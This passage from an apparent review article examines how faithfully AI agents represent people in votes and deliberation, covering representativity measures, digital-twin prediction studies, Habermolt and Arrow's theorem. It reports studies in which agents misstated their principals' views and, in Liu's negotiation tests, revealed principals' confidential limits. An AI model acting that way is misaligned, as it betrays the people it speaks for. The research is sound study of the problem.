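If 𝒯 contains only majority rule, the agent's representativity is 0, a perfect score. If 𝒯 also contains unanimity, it is 1, the worst possible score, even though the agent casts the same wrong vote in both cases. A claim that an agent represents C faithfully is therefore incomplete without a list of the mechanisms it covers. A developer who tested the agent only under majority rule could honestly report a perfect score for an agent that would be dangerous in a group where each member has a veto.

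### People whose votes rarely decide anything

Under majority rule, C is not decisive, meaning she could not have changed the outcome by voting differently. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes a voter's power by her menu, the set of outcomes she can bring about given what the others want. C's menu contains only one outcome, so an agent voting on her behalf would still have a representativity of 0 if it voted at random or worked against her.

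In a large electorate, changing one person's vote rarely changes the outcome. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) shows that if *N* people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the chance that a given voter is decisive is about 0.8/√*N*. With 10,001 voters this is 0.8 per cent, so an agent that always voted against its principal's wishes would leave the outcome unchanged 99.2 per cent of the time.

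Kirsch calls a voter successful when the outcome is the one she voted for, whether or not her vote was decisive. Votes are rarely independent in practice, so he also considers voters who share a leaning that varies from one issue to the next, with every level of support from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. A voter is then decisive only once in *N* votes, but she gets the outcome she wants about three-quarters of the time. So people can be content with the results of many votes in which their agents made no difference.

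C loses nothing if one agent's error leaves the outcome unchanged, but errors by many agents can add up. Suppose 5,300 of 10,001 citizens support a proposal, and the agents of 400 supporters wrongly vote against it. The proposal now gets 4,900 votes and fails. Yet each agent gets a perfect score, because replacing any one citizen with her agent while everyone else votes in person doesn't change the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues' definition allows all the participants to be replaced at once, which would reveal the problem. It would not reveal which agents voted wrongly, and errors in opposite directions could still cancel out. Errors in the same direction are a realistic worry when thousands of agents run on the same model.

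The evaluator can answer this objection more directly by widening 𝒯 to include a rule under which C alone decides. Under this rule, any wrong vote by the agent changes the outcome. The rule doesn't have to be one that anyone would use to govern a street. For a simple vote, the measure then serves the same purpose as comparing the agent's vote with C's.

Looking at more than one decision can also reveal the error. Under a rule called Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Each voter then gains 1, and the winning option's supporters lose a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. If C votes "no" on the Sunday closure and loses, her weight rises to 2, while A and B fall to 0.5 each. The next time the three split the same way, C wins by 2 to 1. If her agent wrongly votes "yes", the closure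 still passes, but all three share the loss and stay at 1, so C loses the later decision by 2 to 1.

In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated rules of this kind with 20 voters and 50 decisions. When a voter was absent, an agent trained on her earlier votes voted in her place. With these agents, influence stayed about as evenly spread as under full turnout until more than half the voters were absent. Beyond that, the agents had too few real votes to learn from.

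The paper also proposes an outcome-based measure called overlap, the share of decisions in which the result with agents matches either the result if everyone had voted or the result if only those present had voted. Counting matches with the second result makes the measure much too lenient. An agent that never approved anything would always reproduce the result among those present, so it would get a perfect score without representing its principal.

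### Reasons, payoffs and averages

Suppose C's agent correctly votes "no", but tells the neighbours that she can't stand the noise of children playing, when her real reason is that an ambulance might not get through. If the mechanism only counts votes, the outcome is the same as if the agent had given her real reason, so it passes the whole-episode test. But the neighbours now think worse of her, and they haven't heard an argument that might have persuaded them on another occasion.

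A wider set of payoff functions can deal with part of this. The outcome is the final state, which can include the whole record of the discussion, so an evaluator could add a function that gives a point if the record contains C's worry about ambulances. But some of what people value about taking part would be hard to include. For example, every agent would fail a function that gave a point for C having spoken in person.

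The definition also seems to require knowing people's payoffs, but these depend on the type θᵢ, which nobody can observe, and people may not have settled preferences. A wider 𝒬 helps here too. If the averages match for every possible payoff function, each outcome must have the same probability with the agent as without it, so nobody needs to know what C wants. This works well for a vote with two outcomes, but when the outcome is a written statement, every change of wording makes a different outcome. Someone then has to judge which statements are similar enough to count as the same, which again requires some idea of what matters to the people involved.

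Because the formula compares averages, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose the neighbours are deciding how many Sundays a year to close the street. With C in the room, they always settle on 26. With her agent in her place, they settle on none half the time and all 52 the other half. If the payoff is the number of car-free Sundays, both averages are 26 and the agent gets a perfect score. A second payoff function, which gives a point for any number between 20 and 30, would expose the error. The second function has to measure something different, because if the averages of the functions already in 𝒬 match, so does the average of any weighted sum of them.

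One objection to the standard itself applies however large the set is. The formula compares the agent with what C would actually have done, so if she would have misread the ballot, or voted out of fear of her landlord, a faithful agent must do the same. This makes the agent a delegate in a very literal sense. Fulay and colleagues observe that most research on AI representatives uses a similar standard and scores models against the preferences people express. Applying the standard also requires knowing what C would have done. A trial in which she and the agent both take part can show this, but once the agent votes in her place, her own choice can no longer be observed.

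Each mechanism or payoff function that an evaluator adds to the sets can only make an agent's representativity worse or leave it unchanged. Adding enough of them brings back the demand for an exact copy, including the choice between "while" and "whilst". Jarrett and colleagues adapted their idea from work on planning, where larger sets have a similar effect. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) asked which simplified models of an environment are good enough for an AI system to plan with. They count two models as equivalent if they give the same results for a chosen set of behaviours and scoring functions. As the chosen set grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. A sensible set for evaluating an agent would contain the mechanisms it will really face, plus a few that catch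 errors the others hide, such as the rule under which C alone decides.

### The experiment with British participants

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to represent people in this sense. They used existing data from the Habermas Machine, the system that writes consensus statements in their working example. The data covered 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people, on topics such as a wealth tax and whether children should have to pass a literacy test before leaving primary school.

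The agents replaced people only in criticising the draft statement. Each agent saw the question, the draft, the opinion its principal had already written on that question, and her opinions and criticisms from other discussions. This is an easier task than many agents would face in practice. For example, the Habermolt agents that Low and colleagues studied may have only their stored memory of a user to go on.

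The researchers trained two language models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and one with 30 billion, to predict the criticisms people had written. They then tested the models on 330 discussions involving people and questions that were not in the training data. They also tested both models without this training.

One participant had supported a wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The trained 30-billion-parameter model's response agreed with the draft and repeated this worry. The trained 1-billion-parameter model's response matched the participant's position but left out the worry, and only added that the draft captured the nuances well. Without the training, the 30-billion-parameter model's response questioned whether the tax should exist at all.

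The researchers tested whether such differences mattered by putting either one agent's criticism or a whole group's into the Habermas Machine and comparing the revised statement with the one produced from the people's own criticisms. A separate model predicted how much each participant would agree with each statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly when untrained models wrote the criticisms, but little or not at all when trained models did.

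The researchers also asked a much larger language model to compare the statements. When one agent took part, the choice of model made little difference, and even the untrained 1-billion model came within 13 per cent of the best possible score. When agents replaced the whole group, the gap grew to 30 per cent, and the trained 30-billion model did notably better than the others. Jarrett and colleagues suspect this pattern arises because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard criticisms that differ greatly from the rest. If so, a person with an unusual view seldom changed the outcome of these discussions, and replacing one participant at a time was a lenient test, as it is under majority rule.

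The agents predicted a person's words much better when they were given her earlier opinions and criticisms than when they were given only her age, region, party and other demographic details. Giving them both was almost no better than giving them the earlier writing alone. This suggests that the agents were responding to the individual as well as to her demographic group.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the definition than it may appear. No participant said whether she accepted an agent's criticism or the statement it led to. The researchers used a model to predict her agreement instead. The formula requires the worst case over a set of mechanisms and payoff functions, but they used one mechanism and one payoff model. They also trained the agents to predict people's words, which is closer to the copying test than to the whole-episode test they defend. They suggest that future work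 could train agents directly for equivalent outcomes.

The agents were also intended for simulation, so that a designer could try out a decision procedure cheaply before real people use it. The designer would still have to evaluate the procedure with real people. The paper explicitly does not advocate using such agents in place of humans who can be held accountable. Its models are small by current standards, so a newer model might well do better, but it would not supply the missing human judgements.

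### Definitions based on preferences, loyalty and duties

Later work has defined faithfulness in other ways. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, compare what an agent expresses with its principal's preference, which they treat as a single number θ. The agent starts with a guess μ about people in general. If its principal reveals an amount α about herself, the preference it expresses is on average

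λ(α)·θ + [1 − λ(α)]·μ

where the weight λ(α) rises from 0, if she reveals nothing, to 1, if she reveals everything. Revealing more takes more effort, and revealing everything would take infinite effort. The team's decision is the average of what the agents express, and each person's loss is her squared distance from this decision plus the cost of her effort.

Suppose Alice's preference is 80, Bob's is 30 and the model's guess for each is 50. If they met in person, they would settle on 55, which is 25 away from each of them. Now suppose each reveals enough for their agent to give their true preference a weight of one half and the guess the other half. Alice's agent reports 65, Bob's reports 40, and the decision is 52.5. Bob is better off than if he had spoken for himself, even though his agent misstated his view by 10 points. Alice is worse off, and the sum of their squared distances from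 the decision rises from 1,250 to 1,262.5. Chen and colleagues prove that using agents never reduces this sum, although individuals can gain.

In this model, how well an agent represents someone depends partly on how much she chooses to reveal and partly on what others do. If Alice's and Bob's views are on opposite sides of the model's guess, each has a reason to reveal more so that the other does not pull the decision away. If their views are on the same side, each can save effort by relying on the other to reveal more. People whose views are close to the model's guess need to reveal very little, while people with unusual views have to put in more effort to be represented equally well. The model includes only two people and describes each with a single number, so it can't show how large these effects would be in practice.

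In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) starts by asking whether a person should be honest with her own agent. Dube calls an agent loyal if, when the person describes herself honestly, it does the best thing for her that any description could have led it to do. If it does something worse for her, the shortfall is the agent's "within-range regret". Dube proves that this equals the most the person could gain by lying to the agent.

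In one of the paper's examples, an agent bids for its principal in an auction, and a safety rule limits each bid to 40 per cent of the value she reports. Her best bid would be half of what the item is worth to her. If it is worth 100 and she says so, the agent bids only 40, but if she says 125, it bids 50. Similarly, an agent that softened its user's political views before stating them could teach her to exaggerate them. Dube imposed a similar rule on language models from five companies, and with all of them, honest reports produced less than the possible gain.

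A loyal agent in Dube's sense does not have to behave as its principal would. If C could get a better result by voting tactically, a loyal agent would do so even if she would never have thought of it herself, whereas Jarrett and colleagues' measure would count any change in the outcome as a departure. But Dube's definition has a similar weakness, because it can accept an agent that ignores C. An agent that votes "yes" whatever C tells it has a within-range regret of zero, because C could not improve its vote by lying to it. Dube points this out and also requires the agent to do nearly as well as if it had been free to choose any action. Even this would not catch a wrong vote when C's vote does not affect the outcome.

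An agent can also wrong its principal without affecting the outcome or giving her a reason to lie. C's agent might cast the vote she wanted but mention her medical history to the neighbours. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, judges agents by the legal duties of human agents: loyalty, obedience to the authority the principal has actually given, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Liu tested 17 openly available language models in 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds and deposits, and checked records of what the agents had done. The headline score, "faithful success", covers the first three duties, and models achieved it in between 6 and 75 per cent of cases. The share of negotiations in which a model revealed the limit its principal would accept ranged from 2 to 80 per cent.

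The percentages come from consumer disputes, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a public decision. The duties would still apply there, and an evaluator can check many of them from a record of the discussion without knowing how C would have voted. These checks do not replace a comparison with her views, because an agent can keep her secrets and stay within its authority while misunderstanding what she thinks about the street.

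## How well do language models speak for real people?

To test how well an agent can predict its principal's views, researchers ask her some questions, have the agent guess her answers without seeing them, and count how often the two match. Since 2024, several teams have done this with hundreds or thousands of people. In some studies, the agents' accuracy came fairly close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. In others, giving the agent hundreds of facts about a person hardly improved its predictions.

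### A test with Brazilian voters

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to a website called Brazucracia helped build a government programme by choosing between two policies at a time. The site took its 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. A visitor might decide, for example, whether investing in renewable energy mattered more than strengthening a scheme for subsidised pharmacies. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each.

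Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo used these choices to test Hidalgo's idea of augmented democracy (Gudiño-Rosero 2026, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*). They fine-tuned six existing language models, or trained them further, on examples from half the participants. Each example contained a participant's demographic details (such as age, sex, education and political leaning), a pair of policies and the policy the participant chose. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from their demographic details.

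The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each predicted about 70 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of these models was yet a personal digital twin, because they were not given participants' earlier choices. Two participants with the same details would therefore have received the same prediction.

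The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-leaning participants always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They divided the choices into four types, by the participant's leaning and whose policy the participant chose. Across the six models this gave 24 comparisons, and the models beat the rule in 21. For instance, when left-leaning participants chose one of Lula's policies, every model predicted at least 80 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the rule. The rule makes no prediction when both policies come from the same candidate, but the models still predicted between 65 and 77 per cent of those choices correctly.

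The models had therefore learned something about people's priorities that party loyalty does not explain. However, the bundle rule also ignores how popular each policy is overall, so a model could beat it partly by learning which policies most participants liked, even if it was poor at distinguishing one participant's preferences from another's.

The models' answers also depended too much on the order of the two policies. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order. Without fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever policy came first.

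### Twins that know more about a person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave their agents much more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the study with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. It read what each person had said, then answered 150 questions as that person. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers withheld the person's own answer to each question and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

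| Source of the predicted answer | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Agent with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An agent given only a person's demographic details predicted their answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. When the agent was given both the interview and the survey answers, its accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the rate at which the person repeated their own answers.

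Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency, because an agent can't be expected to match answers that the person herself would change. By this measure, the best agent here scores 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5). But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent, without representing anyone as an individual. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which built twins of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, reports 87 per cent on the same kind of scale. To tell how much of an agent's score comes from information about the person, we also need the score of an agent given no information about her.

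In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and asked each person's digital twin the same questions. They measured accuracy by distance, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is one-sixth of the scale away and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for agents given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for agents given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

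The extra information did help the twins to tell people apart. Suppose two neighbours rate their support for a policy at 2 and 4 out of 7. An agent that predicts 3 for both is one point out each time, as is an agent that predicts 3 and 5, but the second correctly identifies who supports the policy more. To measure this ability, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to each question, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for agents with demographic facts only. It was lower on political questions.

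Several differences could explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Their agents answered questions from an established survey, and some had access to the person's answers to other parts of it. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict reactions to new material. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, its predictions' correlation with the real answers stayed below 0.29. So 500 answers about someone's personality, reasoning and finances may not contain much information about how she will react to a hiring algorithm, whatever the prediction method. Newer models may also do better, although Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results remained modest.

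Familiar questions also helped in Germany. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from that survey. The twins' best accuracy, measured by distance, was 78.8 per cent, and their best correlation was 0.59. An AI representative voting on a proposal that its principal has never been asked about is probably in a situation more like that of Peng and colleagues' twins.

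More information did not help agents predict how Park and colleagues' participants would play games with real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Agents given the interviews did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone, and they tended to make participants seem more calculating and profit-seeking than they were. People may describe their values accurately in an interview without revealing what they will do when their own money is at stake. The same problem could arise in predicting how people would vote on a tax.

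### Being right about people and being right about groups

Agents can predict most people's votes correctly and still misreport the group's overall support. If 60 per cent of residents support a proposal, agents that vote "yes" for everyone are right about 60 per cent of them but report unanimous support. Conversely, if Alice supports the proposal and Bob opposes it, agents that swap their votes get the total right but misrepresent both people.

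The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, proposes a "Volitional Turing Test" of whether a person can distinguish an agent's choices from those she would have made herself. For its own surveys, it describes an evaluation that is easier to run, in which a model receives a demographic profile and predicts how people who fit it responded. A model could do this well for young Kenyan women, for example, without being able to predict what any one of them thinks.

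Predictions about groups can be useful even when predictions about individuals are mediocre. In the Brazilian study, Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors gave every policy a "win rate", the share of its pairings in which participants chose it. They checked how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates among all 267 participants. A 5 per cent sample, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation between policies. When a model trained on those people also predicted the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, the model added only 7 to 10 percentage points, so it seems to help most when there are very few real answers.

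The improvement was larger when the model also saw some of a participant's own choices, which fits Jarrett and colleagues' finding that a person's earlier writing is more useful than her demographic details. But the study compared the predictions with the views of 267 volunteers, more of them liberal than conservative, so it didn't measure how well the method would estimate the views of Brazilians in general.

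Agents that predict individuals' answers well can still misrepresent how a population's opinions fit together. Park and colleagues measured how closely people's attitudes followed their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 among agents given demographic details and 0.38 among agents given both interviews and surveys. The agents' answers also varied less than people's did. Such agents are likely to portray a conservative who wants higher taxes, or a socialist who opposes immigration, as more typical than she is. In a negotiation, this could hide compromises that people from different parties would accept.

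### Whom the models predict worst

All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and participants with a college education more accurately than those without one. The researchers had balanced the training data, so the political difference did not arise simply because more liberals took part. Peng and colleagues' twins were also less accurate for Americans with less education, and for those with lower incomes or political views far from the centre. Unlike the models in the Brazilian study, they predicted centrists relatively well.

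Better information can reduce these differences. When agents had only demographic details, Park and colleagues found a gap of 6.9 percentage points between the education groups the agents predicted best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 2.7 points. The consistency of people's own answers over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between these groups, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The corresponding gap between ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

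This suggests that a platform could treat people more equally by learning more about each of them. Those with the least time or trust might refuse a long interview, but it may not need to last two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

### When errors change the result

Suppose a share *s* of voters supports a proposal. Let *a* be the share of supporters whose agents wrongly vote "no", and *b* the share of opponents whose agents wrongly vote "yes". The expected share of "yes" votes is

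*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

If 52 per cent of 1,001 voters support a proposal and each voter's agent has an independent 20 per cent chance of casting the wrong vote, the expected share in favour is 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2, or 51.2 per cent. Random errors bring the expected result closer to a tie because more votes switch away from the larger side than towards it.

The number of "yes" votes will usually differ a little from the expected 513, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the difference) of √(1,001 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13 votes. The proposal needs 501 votes to pass, so it fails about one time in six. If the agents are wrong 30 per cent of the time, roughly the error rate of most of the Brazilian models, it fails more than one time in four.

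In a larger electorate, random errors rarely change the result. With 100,001 voters and the same 20 per cent error rate, the expected "yes" total is about 1,200 votes above half, while the standard deviation is only about 126. The proposal will almost certainly pass, as it should, but about 20,000 agents will have voted against their principals' wishes.

Now suppose that only 48 per cent support the proposal. Every supporter's agent votes correctly, but one opponent in ten has an agent that wrongly votes "yes". The share in favour becomes 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.1, or 53.2 per cent, so the proposal passes even though most people oppose it. These agents cast 94.8 per cent of votes correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the agents that made random errors. Adding more voters makes the wrong result more certain, because all the errors favour the same side.

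Unequal accuracy can have the same effect. If an electorate is evenly divided, and agents misreport 10 per cent of supporters and 30 per cent of opponents, the proposal appears to have 60 per cent support. A platform that represents liberals more accurately than conservatives could produce such a result on any question that divides them, even if no agent was designed to favour either side.

To judge whether a platform will get elections right, we therefore need to know both its overall accuracy and whether its errors cancel out. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that many do not. On a typical question, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. The average of ten randomly chosen people would typically differ by about 1/√10, or 0.32, standard deviations, so hundreds of twins were about as informative as ten people. If the twins' errors had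 been independent, averaging so many answers would have brought the result much closer to the people's average.

Some of these errors had a clear direction. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the twins' answers showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less agreement that targeted advertising invades privacy. If agents like these voted on whether to restrict hiring algorithms, their votes might understate public support for the restriction.

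Park and colleagues found less bias with their newer model and richer information. The average discrepancy fell to 0.16 standard deviations, which by the same rough conversion is about as accurate as asking a random sample of 40 people, and there was almost no overall shift towards liberal or conservative answers. Fulay and colleagues' trustees did shift towards the models' own defaults, but they were judging what would benefit invented people, whereas Park and colleagues' agents were predicting what real people would say. Even if errors cancel out across many questions, they can still change the result of a vote on one of them. Before agents vote on a proposal, it would make sense to ask a random sample of their principals how they would vote and compare the totals with the agents'.

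### What happened on Habermolt

In prediction studies, agents answer questions that researchers choose, whereas on Habermolt they speak for their users in public debates. Low and colleagues had recorded 140 debates, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions there by late May 2026.

Each agent uses a single memory of its user in every debate, and the interview questions it chooses can influence what goes into that memory. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys's account of their own project, gives the example of a debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban when asked how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

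When the agent joins a debate, it uses the memory to write an opinion of two to four sentences. It is instructed to begin with a clear claim and not to hedge or present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say it has no clear position. It can then read everyone's opinions and propose a statement for the group to adopt. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs.

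Suppose nine agents rank statements A, B and C. Six prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A, so each statement loses to another. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories, which are chains of majorities, and each chain is as strong as its smallest majority. A wins because its victories over B and C are stronger than theirs over A. It beats C through B with a strength of six, while C beats A directly with a strength of five. It beats B directly with a strength of six, while B beats A through C with a strength of five.

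A debate has no fixed end. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent considers it. When a user changes her agent's opinion or ranking, the platform recalculates the winner. The group's position at any moment may therefore depend partly on rankings that no person, and in some cases no agent, has considered.

### What similar opinions can show about fidelity

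Low and colleagues measured how similar the agents' opinions in each debate were. They could not check directly whether the opinions were right, because most users had never stated their own view on the question. Software turned each opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

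| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt's own system | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent running on another system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions were less alike when the agent had just interviewed its user about the topic. This suggests that agents working from memory fill the gaps with what a language model would normally say. The cause is probably not a quirk of one model, because agents running on other systems, which presumably used a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another. Agents with more text about their users in memory wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

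Fidelity is harder to infer. The users may really have agreed with one another. Those who chose to be interviewed may already have had more distinctive views, and that group included only 33 opinions. The measure may also count two agents as similar just because they write in the same style.

More variety would not prove that the agents had become more faithful, either. Suppose a software fault swapped Alice's opinion with Bob's. The average similarity would stay the same, although the platform would misrepresent both of them. If the agents invented a different eccentric opinion for each user, similarity and fidelity would both fall. High similarity is a useful warning, especially when people are known to disagree, but only the users' own answers can confirm a problem. Low and colleagues themselves call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithful representation.

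### Statements everyone accepts and statements someone can use

Even if each opinion is faithful, the group's final statement may be too vague to act on. Low and colleagues used the opinions from ten debates to compare Habermolt's method with nine other ways of producing a statement. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the results. For each user's profile, a judge chose between the statement being tested and one that a single model had written from all the opinions. The judges also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (text that reads like drafted law).

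| Method | Preferred to the comparison statement (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between broad support and specificity. A statement close to the views everyone already shares tends to be general, while one that names who must do what, and by when, will lose some people's support. For example, "Governments should make AI transparent" might satisfy everyone in a debate. A requirement to publish safety tests within 30 days would give an official something to act on, but some participants would think 30 days too short.

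The size of the trade-off depends heavily on which model is the judge, however. Making the statement specific eliminated most of its support according to OpenAI's model, but reduced its support by only six percentage points according to Anthropic's. No user said which statement she preferred, so we don't know how vague a statement must be for people to support it. Their agents may require more vagueness than they would.

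### Why so few people corrected their agents

Habermolt's weekly emails gave users a chance to correct their agents by showing them an action that a language model had picked because it seemed likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on Habermolt's own system had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys think the low stakes partly explain this, since people have little reason to check an agent if the debate won't change anything. They might check more often if a vote affected their rent. But the platform is meant for people who lack the time to take part, and checking an agent also takes time.

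The few complaints that users explained to their agents give some idea of what goes wrong. Some users said the agent had overstated their views and corrected it, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others wanted it to mention a second consideration alongside the position it took. One couldn't understand her opinion because the agent had written it in expert language. The agents were instructed never to hedge or present both sides, which may have contributed to the first two problems. There were only 12 such exchanges, and about half followed an email that pointed users to suspicious cases, so they can't show how common these errors are.

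Correcting an opinion usually updates the agent's memory, which should improve its later contributions, but it does not change what the agent has already said in similar debates. If Ruth's agent has misstated her view of privacy in 20 debates, she has to find and correct all 20. People whose agents do more for them may therefore have more work to do when they discover a mistake.

### Approval from people who helped to build their agents

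People might notice more mistakes if they helped to design their agents. The home-energy study *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, by Michael Fell of University College London, offers some evidence from 12 people. Fell drafted each agent's description from a survey of the person's values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed substantially, Fell updated the description and tried again.

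By the end of the study, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But participants and their agents had also answered a new set of questions separately, and the match between each participant's answers and their agent's ranged from almost complete agreement to almost complete disagreement. Unlike participants, who sometimes chose neither side, the agents always chose one, and they expressed strong support or opposition more often.

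Several of the agents' errors were in the same direction. One proposal was to slow the charging of electric cars when there was little renewable power. Whenever a participant and her agent took opposite sides on this, the participant opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. The participants worried about needing their cars urgently, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the electricity grid. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but shared errors like this can reverse a vote.

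Fell suggests several reasons why people trusted these agents anyway. They mostly saw the agent succeed during the interview, because a serious failure led to another attempt. People also tend to think general descriptions, such as horoscopes, are specific to them, and to value things they helped make. Some preferred the agent's answer because it was more considerate than their own. One participant had supported a pricing scheme because it might stop people watching television all day. After reading the agent's answer, which expressed concern for households that could not easily change their habits, the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want".

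A good argument may have persuaded the participant, in which case accepting the agent's answer was reasonable. Fell also points out that people's views on unfamiliar questions can change quickly, so the later survey is not a fixed standard for judging the agents. But no participant could see that the agents resembled one another, or that several of them erred in the same direction, because discovering this requires comparing many agents with many people.

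Fell's participants never saw how well their agents had done on the new questions. Seeing the results might have reduced their confidence, or at least shown them which subjects not to delegate. He suggests restricting agents to areas where tests have shown good agreement, or letting users decide whether to restrict them. The tests would need to use questions that were not used to build the agent, and people would need to answer before seeing the agent's answers.

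## How can one system represent a whole population?

Even if every agent represented its principal's preferences perfectly, a group would still need a rule for combining what the agents report, and two sensible rules can give different decisions. Suppose five neighbours want to put a bench, a tree or a bicycle rack at the end of their street. Three rank the bench first, the tree second and the rack third. The other two rank the tree first, the rack second and the bench third. The bench beats each other option by three votes to two. But under the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, the tree gets 7 points, the bench 6 and the rack 2, so the tree wins.

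A supporter of the Borda count could point out that nobody ranks the tree last. But suppose the council then announces that it has no racks. With two options left, each agent gives one point to its principal's favourite, and the bench wins by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed her mind about the bench or the tree and the agents have reported every ranking correctly.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids all such problems. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one collective ranking of at least three options. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

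- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the missing rack example showed. Majority voting between pairs of options breaks the first, because it can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, always finds a winner even when there is a cycle, but it also breaks the third condition.

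Majority voting produces no cycles, however, if the neighbours are choosing how many Sundays a year to close the street and each prefers numbers closer to her own ideal. A rule could also use more information than rankings, such as how strongly people feel. But this requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and it can reward people who overstate theirs, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out. Whoever builds a system to represent a population therefore has to decide which condition to give up, however accurate its agents are.

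### When a majority contradicts itself

Rankings leave out people's reasons, but a group that tries to agree on reasons can run into a different problem. Ruth, Omar and Jean are deciding whether to ban delivery robots from the pavement on their street. They agree that they should ban the robots if both the robots endanger people who walk slowly and those people's safety should come before convenient deliveries. Otherwise, they should allow the robots.

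| | The robots endanger people who walk slowly | Their safety should come before convenience | The street should ban the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
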